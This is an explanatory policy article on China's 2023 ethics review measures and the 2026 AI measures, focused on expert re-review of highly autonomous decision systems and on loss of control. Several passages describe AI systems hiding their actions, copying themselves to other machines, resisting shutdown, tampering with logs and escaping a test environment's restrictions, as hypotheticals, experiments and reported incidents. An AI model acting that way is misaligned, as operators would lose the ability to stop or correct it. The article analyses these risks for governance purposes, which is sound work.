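# Highly autonomous decision systems in China's 2023 science and technology ethics review measures

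## The 2023 ethics review measures and the worry about uncontrollable AI

China's Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial), or the 2023 Measures, require universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies to get a committee's approval before starting ethically risky research. They took effect on 1 December 2023 and apply to every field of science and technology. For a short list of activities, a panel of outside experts must also review the project. One of these activities is the development of highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. The 2023 Measures do not contain the phrase "loss of control", but because of this item they may be the closest thing Chinese law has to a rule on uncontrollable AI.

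An ethics review is a check on a research plan by people who are not running the project. The practice comes from medicine. Before a trial of a new drug, for example, a committee asks whether the likely benefit justifies the risk, whether the patients understand what they are agreeing to, and whether the most vulnerable patients have enough protection. It can approve the plan, ask for changes or reject it. China's health ministry issued provisional rules for the ethics review of biomedical research in 2007, and its successor agency issued fuller ones in 2016 (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). The 2016 rules told medical institutions to set up their own ethics committees, so reviewers and researchers often had the same employer.

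### From gene-edited babies to a general rule

In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos, altering a gene called CCR5 so that the children of a father with HIV might resist the virus. Twin girls were born, and the experiment was condemned around the world. Ethics review should have stopped it, but two accounts describe different failures in the institution's own review. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*, a paper on Chinese embryo research law, reports that the case involved fabricated ethics review forms, while Zou and colleagues write that the institution's committee did not comply with the regulations. They also cite Chen Yongchuan of the Army Medical University, who complained that committee members served without relevant training and that review procedures had no clear administrative supervision.

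Guidelines from 2003 already prohibited this kind of clinical work but specified no charge or sentence. So the court that sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019 had to rely on the criminal law's ban on unlicensed medical practice.

Reform followed on two tracks. In medicine, the National Health Commission's 2021 draft rules called for a higher ethics committee to review projects that raised serious ethical conflicts, an arrangement that looks much like the outside panel of 2023. The other track extended ethics review beyond medicine. In July 2019 China adopted a plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Commission. Published accounts disagree on when the commission was established. *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* gives October 2019, while Zou and colleagues give October 2021. Zhang (2026), in *China's regulatory regime for medical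 biotechnology*, places the commission under the Central Science and Technology Commission, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body on science, and lists subcommittees for artificial intelligence, the life sciences and medicine, the last two of which had a much longer history of ethics review.

At a forum of Chinese researchers published as *Research ethics*, a participant, Duan, expected that a revision of the country's basic science law would give ethics governance a legal foundation. Another participant, Poo, warned that there would still be more breaches without rigorous enforcement. The lawyers 顾, 尤 and 郑杜 (2023) point out in *简评《科技伦理审查办法（试行）（征求意见稿）》* that the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, as revised in 2021, does call for better ethics institutions and norms.

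In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2025), which already outlined most of the later system. Under the Opinions, institutions that work in the life sciences, medicine or AI are to set up ethics committees. The national commission is to draw up a list of high-risk activities, and ministries and local authorities are to have experts check the committees' decisions about such activities. The national ethics society that the Opinions called for was not established until 27 November 2026, at Fudan University in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026).

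The Opinions lacked procedures. *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (顾, 尤 and colleagues, 2023) describes the general ethics documents of these years as broad guidance with few practical provisions. The Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft to fill the gap on 4 April 2023. The draft already covered highly autonomous systems. The summary that opens CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Scientific and Technological Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* lists them alongside human subjects and laboratory animals as a sign of ethically fraught research.

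### Who issued the final text

The final text bears the date 7 September 2023, and the ministry released it on 8 October. Ten bodies signed the covering notice, 科技部's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023):

- the Ministry of Science and Technology, which also interprets the 2023 Measures
- the Ministry of Education
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs
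- the National Health Commission
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences
- the Chinese Academy of Engineering
- the China Association for Science and Technology, an umbrella body for scientific societies
- the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces

The notice also states that the Central Science and Technology Commission approved the text. This approval gives the 2023 Measures more political weight than their legal rank suggests, since they rank below laws, regulations and ministry rules. The military signature is harder to interpret. It shows that the body in charge of defense research was involved in making the rules, but the text's only instruction on national security and state secrets is to handle such matters in accordance with the law.

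Nothing in the official presentation suggests that runaway AI was a leading motive. Xinhua's *China unveils trial guideline on review of sci-tech ethics* (2023) gave the aim as fixing unclear responsibilities, nonstandard procedures and imperfect mechanisms. Global Times' *China rolls out pilot ethical reviews measures on scientific and technological activities* (2023) summarized the first five items on the list of activities that need a second review, but left out the last two, one of which was autonomous systems. A newspaper's summary is weak evidence of the drafters' intentions, but one would expect a state newspaper to include an item that the government regarded as a landmark in AI safety.

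### The seven entries

The second review is called expert re-review (*fuhe*, 复核). Jiang (2023), in *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*, calls it a "second ethics review", and some translations say "expert reconsideration". A ministry or provincial authority convenes an expert panel, which examines the first committee's opinion and agrees or disagrees with it. 周, 孙 and 周 (2024), in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, an article in a Chinese medical ethics journal, single out the list and the expert panel as innovations of the 2023 Measures.

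The re-review list, which the 2023 Measures carry as an annex, has seven entries. Four belong to the life sciences and three to AI.

| Item | Activity | Field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Synthesizing new species with major effects on human health, values or the environment | Life sciences |
| 2 | Putting human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and growing them into whole animals | Life sciences |
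| 3 | Basic research that alters the genetic material of human germ cells, fertilized eggs or early embryos | Life sciences |
| 4 | Clinical studies of brain implants for neurological and mental illness | Life sciences |
| 5 | Developing systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect behavior, emotions or health | AI |
| 6 | Developing algorithms and applications that can mobilize public opinion or steer social attitudes | AI |
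| 7 | Developing highly autonomous decision systems for risky settings | AI |

In CSET's English translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), item 7 covers work to develop "automated decision-making systems with a high degree of autonomy" for settings where safety or people's health is at risk. The 2023 Measures do not define "a high degree of autonomy."

The list covers work that the state is willing to allow but does not want to leave to an institution's own committee, so being on it does not make an activity illegal. Item 3, for example, covers basic research on human embryos, which China permits, but not the implanting of edited embryos, which made the 2018 case notorious and is now a crime. Likewise, a developer may build an autonomous system if the reviewers agree.

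On 3 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced trial measures on AI ethics review and services (the 2026 AI Measures), which it had issued with nine other bodies. They apply the 2023 system to AI. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) listed controllability among the things reviewers should look at. The re-review list that goes with the measures, as the trade newspaper 中国电子报 printed it, repeats items 5 to 7 of the 2023 list word for word, despite two and a half years of very fast progress in AI. The autonomy entry is now third of three.

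### What loss of control means

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, limits the term to cases where systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires only that there be no clear path to regaining control. The broader sense is more useful for a question about law, since a regulator would want to step in well before recovery became impossible.

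If a hospital system that sets drug doses gets one wrong because the patient is unlike anyone in its training data, that is an ordinary malfunction. It may kill the patient, but the staff can switch the system off and set doses themselves. If an employee uses the system to poison someone, that is misuse, because the system does what a person wants and the harm comes from that person's intent. It becomes loss of control only if the system keeps acting while the staff try and fail to stop it, perhaps because it has hidden what it is doing or copied itself to another machine.

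Loss of control and misuse can overlap in practice. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the 2026 report classifies loss of control as a malfunction, alongside everyday reliability failures, and treats misuse separately. But the report also acknowledges that someone could deliberately design or instruct a system to undermine human control, and the Singapore Consensus makes a similar point about people who choose to release highly agentic systems. The report distinguishes this active loss of control from a passive form, in which people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that they gradually lose control without any system resisting them.

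Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. But the evidence has become more concrete. The Singapore Consensus, from August 2026, cites recent experiments on AI systems that replicate themselves or resist shutdown, and proposes tracking such abilities as precursors.

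According to the International AI Safety Report, active loss of control requires a system capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The autonomy entry is relevant to the first and third, because it depends on how independently a system acts and how dangerous its setting is. It does not address propensity or distinguish between kinds of failure. If the hospital's dosing system is autonomous enough, the entry covers it whether the danger is a miscalculation or a machine that will not switch off.

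### Rules on services and rules on research

Most Chinese AI rules would not apply to the dosing system while it was still in the laboratory, because they regulate services. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) is a survey of these rules written for companies. The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, bind providers that use algorithms to push online information to users in China. The rules on deep synthesis, meaning AI-generated text, voices, images and the like, have applied since January 2023 to providers of such services and suppliers of the technology behind them. Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilize people must register their algorithms with the authorities, and for recommendation algorithms they must also carry out a security assessment. These rules mostly address worries about what reaches the public.

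A company that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally offers no such service. If the model escaped its developers' control during testing, the service rules would have had little chance to apply beforehand. The 2023 Measures apply earlier, because they cover "scientific research, technology development, and other S&T activities" and require an institution to get approval before the project begins. The 2026 AI Measures also focus on research and development. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, they treat the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI services as separate regimes. On 30 November 2026, the Ministry of Science and Technology also issued ethics guidelines for robot research and development, which call for ways to suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operation manually, according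 to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026).

The autonomy entry applies while people are still building a system, and its coverage depends on how far the system acts by itself. Anyone worried about loss of control would want both features in a rule, and the service rules have neither. But an entry about autonomy in dangerous settings could just as well address the much older and more familiar problem of machines making dangerous mistakes without supervision. It could also miss a general-purpose model that nobody built for a dangerous setting. Whether the 2023 Measures govern uncontrollable AI, or only some of the automation that resembles it, depends on how the review works and what the entry covers.

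## How an AI project passes first review and expert re-review

Suppose a private company in China wants to develop an AI agent that opens and closes the valves of a chemical plant without an operator's approval. A valve that opens at the wrong moment can burn or poison people, so the project probably falls under the autonomy entry. If it does, it must pass both a first review and expert re-review. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide for companies, says that industrial robots may also come under the entry if they make highly autonomous decisions.

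Under Article 35 of the 2026 AI Measures, the 2023 rules still apply to anything those measures do not cover, so an AI project has to follow both. Because approval must come before the work starts, 段 and colleagues advise companies to check a product against the re-review list while still designing it.

### The company's own committee

Under Article 4 of the 2023 Measures, an institution that works in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. The Measures do not define these areas. Other institutions may set up a committee if they need one.

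Article 9 of the 2026 AI Measures repeats the duty for AI. The draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit". It went out for consultation on 7 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* (2026). The final version dropped those words, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Geopolitechs concludes that every university, institute and company engaged in AI development must now have a committee. That probably goes too far, because Article 9 refers back to Article 4, with its condition about sensitive areas, and Article 12 explains what an institution without a committee should do. The valve company would still be unwise to rely on this gap, since its project could kill people.

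A committee needs at least seven members, including a chair and deputy chairs. Article 7 calls for experts in the relevant science and experts in fields such as ethics and law. The committee must include both men and women, as well as people from outside the institution, though the article does not specify how many. For AI committees, the 2026 AI Measures call for expertise in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Members serve renewable terms of up to five years.

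The company provides the committee's staff, offices and money, and must make sure the committee can work independently. Members have to withdraw from cases where they have a conflict of interest. But most of them can be employees of the company whose projects they review, much as on hospital committees under the 2016 medical rules.

### From risk assessment to a vote

Under Article 9 of the 2023 Measures, researchers first assess the ethical risks of their own project, using a method that the committee has drawn up. If the assessment shows that the project needs ethics review, the project leader applies to the committee. Research on people or laboratory animals always needs review, as does other work that may create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The valve agent has no human research subjects, but a chemical leak could harm health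 and the environment, so the leader would have to apply.

The application describes the project's purpose and plan, its possible risks, and how the team would control them and respond to an emergency. It also covers the team's experience and ethics training, its funding and its conflicts of interest. Under the 2026 AI Measures, the valve company would also have to explain how its algorithm works, where its data come from, how it will test the agent, what software and hardware it expects to produce, and who will use them. It would also need a plan for monitoring risks and giving early warning.

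The committee then decides whether to accept the application. If documents are missing, it must name all of them at once. Once it accepts the application, it generally has 30 calendar days to reach a decision, and it can extend this period in special cases. Neither document limits how long the committee may take to accept an application.

A project like the valve agent goes to a full meeting. At least five members must attend, from the different categories listed in Article 7. The committee can call in the applicants to explain their plan and can invite outside advisers, who do not vote. A decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present, and Article 52 counts exactly two-thirds as enough. The project therefore needs four votes if five or six members attend, and five votes if seven attend.

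The same threshold applies to a rejection. If three of five members vote to approve the valve agent and two vote to reject it, neither side reaches the threshold, and the committee has not made a decision. The 2023 Measures do not cover this situation. The members would probably ask for changes and vote again, and the company could not start in the meantime.

The 2023 Measures give the committee four options: approve the project, approve it after changes, review it again after changes, or reject it. The 2026 AI Measures list only three. Geopolitechs translates the middle one as "approval after modification", but the Chinese text says 修改后再审, which means another review after changes. The industry ministry's explanation in 中国电子报 uses the same phrase. If the committee wanted the valve company to add a manual shutoff, approval after changes would let the work go ahead once the shutoff was in the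 plan, whereas another review would require another vote. However, the Chinese list of options ends with 等, roughly "and so on", so a committee could argue that it may still approve a project on conditions.

A company that disagrees with the decision can appeal only to the committee that made it. Under the 2026 AI Measures, the company has three working days to appeal. If the company's reasons are good enough, the committee has seven working days to decide again.

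### Who decides that a project is on the list

Under Article 5 of the 2023 Measures, the committee also decides whether a project belongs on the re-review list, and no outsider has to confirm its decision. The autonomy entry can therefore miss dangerous systems. For example, the valve company's committee might decide that the company's agent is not highly autonomous, perhaps because an operator watches a screen and could step in. The company would then have no reason to apply for re-review, and the provincial authority might never hear of the project.

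Other parts of the system might reveal the mistake, but not reliably. The company has to register a project's details with the state only if the project is on the list. The committee's yearly report might mention the valve agent, and Article 46 allows anyone to report a violation, but someone would still have to notice that the committee had classified the project wrongly. The committee members, many of whom may work for the company, also know that deciding the project is on the list will probably delay it by a month or more.

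### The outside panel

If the committee passes the valve agent and finds that it is on the list, the company applies to the competent authority for re-review. It sends the original application, the committee's preliminary opinion and anything else the authority asks for. When several institutions share a project, the lead institution applies for all of them. If a partner is foreign, the project also has to pass any ethics review the partner's country requires.

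The authority then puts together a panel of at least five people, made up of leading scientists in the field and experts in ethics, law and similar subjects. CSET's English translation of Article 28 reads as if the panel needed at least five scientific experts, plus the experts in ethics and law. But the Chinese text of the 2023 Measures lists all the types of member before adding 不少于5人, "no fewer than five people", so the minimum covers the whole panel. Three engineers, an ethicist and a lawyer would be enough for the valve agent, and the article doesn't specify how many of the engineers must know about AI.

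No member of the company's committee may take part in the re-review of a project the committee has reviewed. The panel's experts must declare any direct interest in the project and keep what they learn confidential. They examine whether the committee's opinion follows the rules and is reasonable. Article 30 lets them work in any "appropriate manner", so they do not have to hold a meeting. They can ask the committee and the researchers for explanations.

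The panel can only agree or disagree. Its opinion needs the support of at least two-thirds of all its members, a slightly stricter rule than the committee's, which counts only those present. On a panel of five, four experts must support the same opinion, even if one is absent. As with the committee, a vote of three to two produces no valid opinion either way.

The authority generally has 30 days from receiving the application to send the panel's opinion to the company. The company's committee, rather than the state, then makes the final decision on the basis of that opinion. However, the panel can in effect veto the project, because under Article 47 an institution commits a violation if it starts a listed activity without passing both reviews. Neither document provides an appeal against the panel's opinion.

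Geopolitechs describes the whole process as "quasi-administrative approval" and compares it to the regulation of drugs and medical research. The description fits expert re-review, in which a state authority picks the experts and a project cannot proceed without their agreement. It fits the first review much less well, because no official takes part and an AI project that is not on the list can be approved entirely within the company.

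### After approval

The company must register the project on a national platform run by the Ministry of Science and Technology within 30 days of the final approval. It submits the project plan and information about both reviews, and must keep the entry up to date. Work can start before registration, so work on the valve agent could be under way for almost a month before the project appeared on the platform. The provincial authority would already know about the project from the re-review.

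The committee continues to review projects after approving them. These reviews should generally be no more than 12 months apart for ordinary projects, and the limit is six months for listed projects. The committee checks whether the researchers are following the plan, whether their safety measures are in place and whether the risks have changed. It can suspend or end a project.

The committee needs good information to use this power well, and between reviews it relies on the project leader to report changes that could affect the risks. If the company wanted to move the valve agent from the cooling water to the reactor, the leader would have to tell the committee. A major change in risk requires a new first review and re-review. Replacing the model that runs the agent with a much more capable one should also require both, but someone would first have to recognize the upgrade as a major change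 in ethical risk rather than routine maintenance.

The simplified procedure could make the checks even lighter. It lets two committee members review a project without a full meeting if the risk is no greater than in daily life. It also covers small changes to an approved plan and follow-up reviews of projects that have not changed much. The valve agent would not qualify at the first review. But neither document excludes listed projects from simplified follow-up, so two people might do the half-yearly check on an agent that controls a chemical plant. If they have doubts, disagree or reach a negative conclusion, the case goes to a full meeting.

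By 31 March each year, the company must also submit two reports on the previous year, one on the committee's work and one on the progress of its listed projects.

### The emergency route

In a public emergency, the committee can use a fast track, which the 2023 Measures generally limit to 72 hours, including expert re-review for a listed project. They do not divide that time between the committee and the outside experts, so a slow committee could leave the experts with almost none. The 2026 AI Measures fix this for AI projects by limiting the first review to 36 hours.

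Suppose an explosion has made part of the chemical plant too dangerous for workers, and the company wants to adapt its agent to close the valves there. If the committee receives the application at 9 a.m. on Monday, it should finish its review by 9 p.m. on Tuesday. The expert panel then has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to complete its re-review.

An emergency review must include at least one committee member with relevant expertise. If no member has it, the committee must invite an outside adviser. Article 39 forbids using an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards, but reviewers probably cannot examine an unfamiliar AI system as thoroughly in a day and a half as in a month.

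### What changed in 2026

Sources give different dates for the 2026 AI Measures. The Chinese text is dated 20 March 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026) records their adoption on that day. AI Safety in China reports that the ministry and its partners issued them on 2 April, and Xinhua covered the ministry's announcement on 3 April. The ten bodies probably adopted the text on 20 March, published it on 2 April and publicized it the next day.

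Article 37 says the measures took effect on the day of issue. The document is dated 20 March, but 段 and colleagues say the measures were published and took effect on 2 April. The document's own date is better evidence of when they legally took effect, but companies could hardly have followed the new rules before they were published, so 2 April is the more realistic starting point for judging what companies did.

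The biggest change is that the 2026 AI Measures let provincial authorities and ministries set up service centers for AI at existing organizations. The 2023 Measures already encouraged specialized and regional review centers, but an institution without a suitable committee had to use another institution's. Under the 2026 AI Measures, a company without a suitable committee can commission a service center to carry out the first review, and an authority can commission one for expert re-review. The authorities supervise the centers, which must have full-time staff with the necessary skills.

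This could help small companies, which may struggle to find seven qualified people, and a center that reviews many AI projects might become better at it than a committee that reviews two a year. It also creates a conflict of interest, because a center that carried out both reviews of the valve agent would be checking its own work. Article 11 bars a center from providing both reviews for the same project. According to AI Safety in China, the drafters added this rule after the consultation. But centers can also sell training and advice, and the article does not stop a center from advising a company on its application and later re-reviewing the project. Panel experts must declare direct interests, which may cover some of these cases.

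China's AI ethics-review centers are still new. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reported in August that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research arm of the industry ministry, was preparing to open one and planned to speed up the work in the second half of the year.

The 2026 AI Measures also specify where to apply for re-review. The 2023 Measures mention both provincial authorities and ministries without dividing the cases between them. Under the 2026 rules, central enterprises, the state-owned companies that answer to the central government, apply to the relevant ministry, as do universities, research institutes and hospitals that belong directly to central bodies. All other applicants go to their provincial authority. The private valve company would therefore apply to its province, while a centrally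 owned oil company with the same project would apply to a ministry.

The arrangement is clear but may lead to uneven standards, because each province convenes its own panels and can write its own detailed rules. In Chongqing, for example, 重庆市科学技术局's *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), issued that December, lists the management, development, supply and use of AI as a separate category of activity that needs ethics review. The 2023 Measures have no such category and cover AI only through its possible effects on people and society.

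Under the 2023 Measures, the Ministry of Science and Technology publishes the list of activities that require expert re-review and can revise it as needed. For AI, it now shares this task with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the two consult other departments. The industry ministry also promotes the AI industry, which gives it technical knowledge but may make it reluctant to add entries that would slow companies down.

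The industry ministry launched a pilot of the new system that ran from 1 June to 30 November 2026. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that it would begin in provincial-level regions with national pilot zones for AI innovation. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026), a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, each region was to nominate one or two cities. Provincial authorities were to write procedures for expert re-review and conduct at least three re-reviews, and the experience would be used to update the list. In late August, 新京报's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026) reported that the ministry was organizing the work in several cities.

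The 2023 Measures already required provinces and ministries to set up a system for expert re-review. In May 2026 the industry ministry was still asking provinces for procedures, which suggests that some had little in place, at least for AI.

### A timetable for the valve agent

The company's project could go through review as follows if everyone used all the time allowed and nobody asked for changes or an extension. The dates are invented, and the company has its own committee.

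| Date | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2027 | The committee accepts the application | None for this step |
| 1 July 2027 | Five members meet, and four vote to pass the project | 30 days from acceptance |
| 5 July 2027 | The provincial authority receives the application for re-review | None for this step |
| 4 August 2027 | The authority reports that four of the panel's five experts agree | 30 days from receipt |
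| 9 August 2027 | The committee gives final approval, and work can begin | None for this step |
| 8 September 2027 | The company registers the project | 30 days from approval |
| 9 February 2028 | The committee completes its first follow-up review | Six months, counted from approval |
| 31 March 2028 | The company submits its reports for 2027 | Fixed date each year |

The company waits 69 days from the acceptance of its application to final approval. A quick committee and panel could finish much sooner. If the committee asked for changes and another review, the wait could easily grow by a month, and a busy panel could add more.

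## Three views of what the measures do about uncontrollable AI

Two reviews and a ten-week wait may well make an accident at the chemical plant less likely, but it is less clear that they would help against an AI system that people cannot stop. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, thinks the review could become an important safety tool. Zhao Jingwu, a law scholar at Beihang University, sees it as an ethical judgment about whether a piece of research is reasonable. Others expect China to control advanced AI by other means, such as safety tests before release or a general AI law. These views overlap, and Concordia's own staff make one of the clearest arguments for using security assessments.

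### The review as a future safety tool

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, published shortly before the 2023 Measures took effect, described some entries on the re-review list as unclear, but said the autonomy entry in particular could include a broad category of AI systems. It also noted that reviews during research and development are unusual in Chinese regulation.

Early review could affect how a system is designed. If a developer planned an agent that reroutes electricity around damaged power lines, reviewers could require a way to disconnect the agent from the grid before the developer designed the system.

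Concordia was also optimistic because the rules are very detailed, which should help enforcement and suggests that officials had thought hard about them. This is only partly right, because the 2023 Measures are precise about votes and deadlines but do not define high autonomy. An official who wants to enforce the autonomy entry needs that definition far more than a deadline.

Concordia AI concluded that the review system "may develop into an important tool" for AI safety, depending on how strictly the authorities enforced it. Concordia AI did not claim that the 2023 Measures come closer than any other Chinese law to governing uncontrollable AI.

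Some Chinese specialists in research ethics are more enthusiastic about the design. 周, 孙 and 周 call the re-review list the foundation of the system and expert re-review its soul. In their view, China is moving away from self-regulation, where an institution makes the final decision on its own research, toward a system where experts and the public make it. They compare the new panels with bodies in the European Union, Britain and the United States that review high-risk research directly and influence whether it gets funding. But they think it is unrealistic to rely on researchers and institutions to report the projects that belong on the list, since researchers often avoid review and institutions may report late or not at all. They also expect panels to apply different standards, so some risky projects could get through.

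*人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025), a newspaper commentary on the draft of the 2026 AI Measures, argues that the rules build ethics into every stage of an AI system's life, from data collection to daily operation. The draft called for continuous monitoring and for logs that would let people trace a problem to a stage and a responsible person. Both matter for loss of control because a system can change after approval. But logs mostly help investigators after something goes wrong, and an agent that hides its actions might tamper with them.

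Concordia AI has returned to the subject several times but has reported little progress. *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a summary of Concordia AI's October 2023 report, described the system as still under construction. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found no policy updates on ethics review by May 2024 and little new information on how companies and research institutions carried it out. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, describes ethics review as one layer of Chinese AI governance, but the most notable developments it reports were in other layers, such as national guidance.

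The 2026 AI Measures did not change Concordia AI's position much. Its *AI Safety in China* said the measures' impact would depend on further details. Some of these should come from supporting standards, in which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Electronics Standardization Institute plan to cover risk assessment, review procedures and the technical skills that reviewers need. The headlines of *AI Safety in China* from July to October 2026 mention a new AI safety framework, a regulator's warning about loss of control and expert drafts of an AI law, but not ethics review.

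Concordia's claim is still conditional three years later. Because public information is lacking, the case for the review as a safety tool still rests mainly on the text of the rules. This lack of information does not show that nothing has happened, since companies rarely publish their internal reviews.

### The review as an ethical judgment

Zhao Jingwu's 2025 law journal article on how to organize AI ethics review, *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构*, begins by complaining that in practice reviews have become a formality or exist only on paper. Zhao blames confusion about what the review is for. Because its function is unsettled, its scope, standards and procedures are also vague. It is also unclear what legal status a review committee has, how the law could strengthen such a weak constraint, and whether legal liability would stop reviews from being a formality.

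Zhao argues that ethics review manages risk, but only in a limited way. It rests on social norms that are not legally binding, and it ends in a moral judgment. Zhao therefore calls it a review of whether scientific and technological innovation is reasonable. It can identify early on uses of AI that might violate ethics or harm human dignity. It mainly concerns how people apply a technology.

For the valve agent, the committee would ask whether a more efficient plant justifies exposing workers and neighbors to the agent's mistakes. To answer, it would need a rough idea of the risk's size. But whether the agent would obey a shutdown command is an engineering question, and seven people with expertise in AI, ethics and law could sensibly discuss the plan without anyone testing this.

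Zhao writes about things getting out of control, a phrase the English abstract puts in quotation marks. Zhao means that the existing review system fails to contain the ethical risks of AI, not that a machine escapes its operators.

Zhao would make the system smaller and connect it to other regulation. Ethics committees and ethics *review* committees would have different roles, and only institutions working in sensitive fields would have to set up a review committee. Regulators would consider the results of ethics reviews and security risk assessments together when deciding what to do. For example, if an ethics committee found the valve agent reasonable but a security assessment showed that it sometimes ignored its operator, regulators could still restrict the agent.

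Zhao also describes three situations that call for ethics review: new ways of applying AI, projects with unusually serious ethical risks, and the work of technology companies that act as gatekeepers. The gatekeeper category would cover some developers regardless of the setting they build for, so it could include makers of general-purpose models, which the autonomy entry might miss. In this respect, Zhao's smaller system might do more about loss of control than the existing one.

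The 2026 AI Measures only partly match Zhao's proposals. If anything, they broadened the duty to set up a committee. But Geopolitechs sees a close link between ethics review and security assessment in the new rules, and reports that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they register an algorithm. If officials apply the rules that way, the people who assess security will at least receive the reviewers' conclusions.

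Zhao's argument works best for the first review of an ordinary project. It is weaker for expert re-review, because the panel's effective veto has legal consequences even if the reasons for it are moral. Similarly, an ethics committee can stop a drug trial without testing the drug.

Like Zhao, the Chinese scholars 周, 孙 and 周 describe rubber-stamping. They attribute it to strict deadlines for grant applications, which lead committees to approve the paperwork without a real review. They want more detailed procedures, closer supervision and tougher action against violations, while Zhao leaves open whether liability would help.

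*人工智能伦理的法律性质* (2024), an article on the legal nature of AI ethics, gives a more hopeful view of turning moral principles into rules that companies can follow and predict. It compares AI with biomedicine and derives three conditions for making AI ethics into law. Engineers must be able to build the moral rule into the technology, the rule must suit the particular setting, and it must work through procedures tied to the technical process. A manual shutoff for the valve agent meets these conditions fairly well, and much better than a general duty to respect human dignity does. If this is right, ethics review could have firm legal content wherever its demands are concrete enough.

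In *科技伦理审查的适应性机制研究*, Ma Jie argues that ethics review is too static for technology that changes quickly. Ma says reviewers should keep adjusting their judgments, principles and background theories to fit one another, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. This would suit AI projects, since a system's abilities can change a great deal between approval and completion, but it would also make it harder for a company to predict what its reviewers will demand.

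### Other ways to control advanced AI

China already checks many public AI services before release, and it could use those checks for more dangerous systems. Hogue-Spears (2026) makes the fullest case for this in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*. In 2023, China extended its algorithm registration and security assessment requirements to public generative AI services that could sway opinion. Companies had filed 346 generative AI services by April 2025.

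The assessment now concentrates on the content a model generates. Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher who wrote a book on AI in China, argues that officials could extend it to a model's capabilities without any new legal theory. They would need standards that define which models require the extra assessment and what evidence developers must submit. Developers would then have to disclose advanced hacking and autonomous abilities, and would face stricter checks after retraining a model or connecting it to new tools. The registration could also limit who may use the model.

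Hogue-Spears expects this partly because of China's past approach. In 2025, for example, China added an AI clause to its Cybersecurity Law instead of passing a separate AI law. Chinese officials could build on a filing system that companies already know, whereas the United States had to improvise controls on its most capable models within about a month in June 2026.

Ng (2024), who works at Concordia AI, had made a similar suggestion two years earlier in *AI Policy in China*. Ng said that if regulators became worried about biological weapons, they could plausibly ask developers to cover them in the safety self-assessments that go with registration. In 2023, when a group of Chinese and Western scientists called for registration and outside audits of the most capable models, Concordia had also remarked that China had similar policies, though these did not yet focus on frontier AI safety.

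The weakness of this approach is that the check happens at release. As Hogue-Spears acknowledges, the generative AI rules don't cover research and internal tools, so an agent that a company builds to manage its own data center would never face the check, even if it could copy itself to other machines. A check at release suits Hogue-Spears's concern, which is mostly about who gets access to a powerful model. Ethics review would be more useful for the data center agent, provided that the company recognizes the need for it.

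The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) mentions an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment. The article covers China's safety frameworks, guidelines for AI agents and research on AI legislation, but it does not mention ethics review. This omission is weak evidence about the law, but it suggests that people who follow the subject look first at other policies.

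Technical standards could provide tests for loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control in a roadmap from China's most influential AI standards body. China Daily quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory calling the new emphasis on keeping technology under human control a "major leap". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the standards committee TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026, and its chair wants to anticipate frontier risks. A month earlier, CAICT had added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark for AI models.

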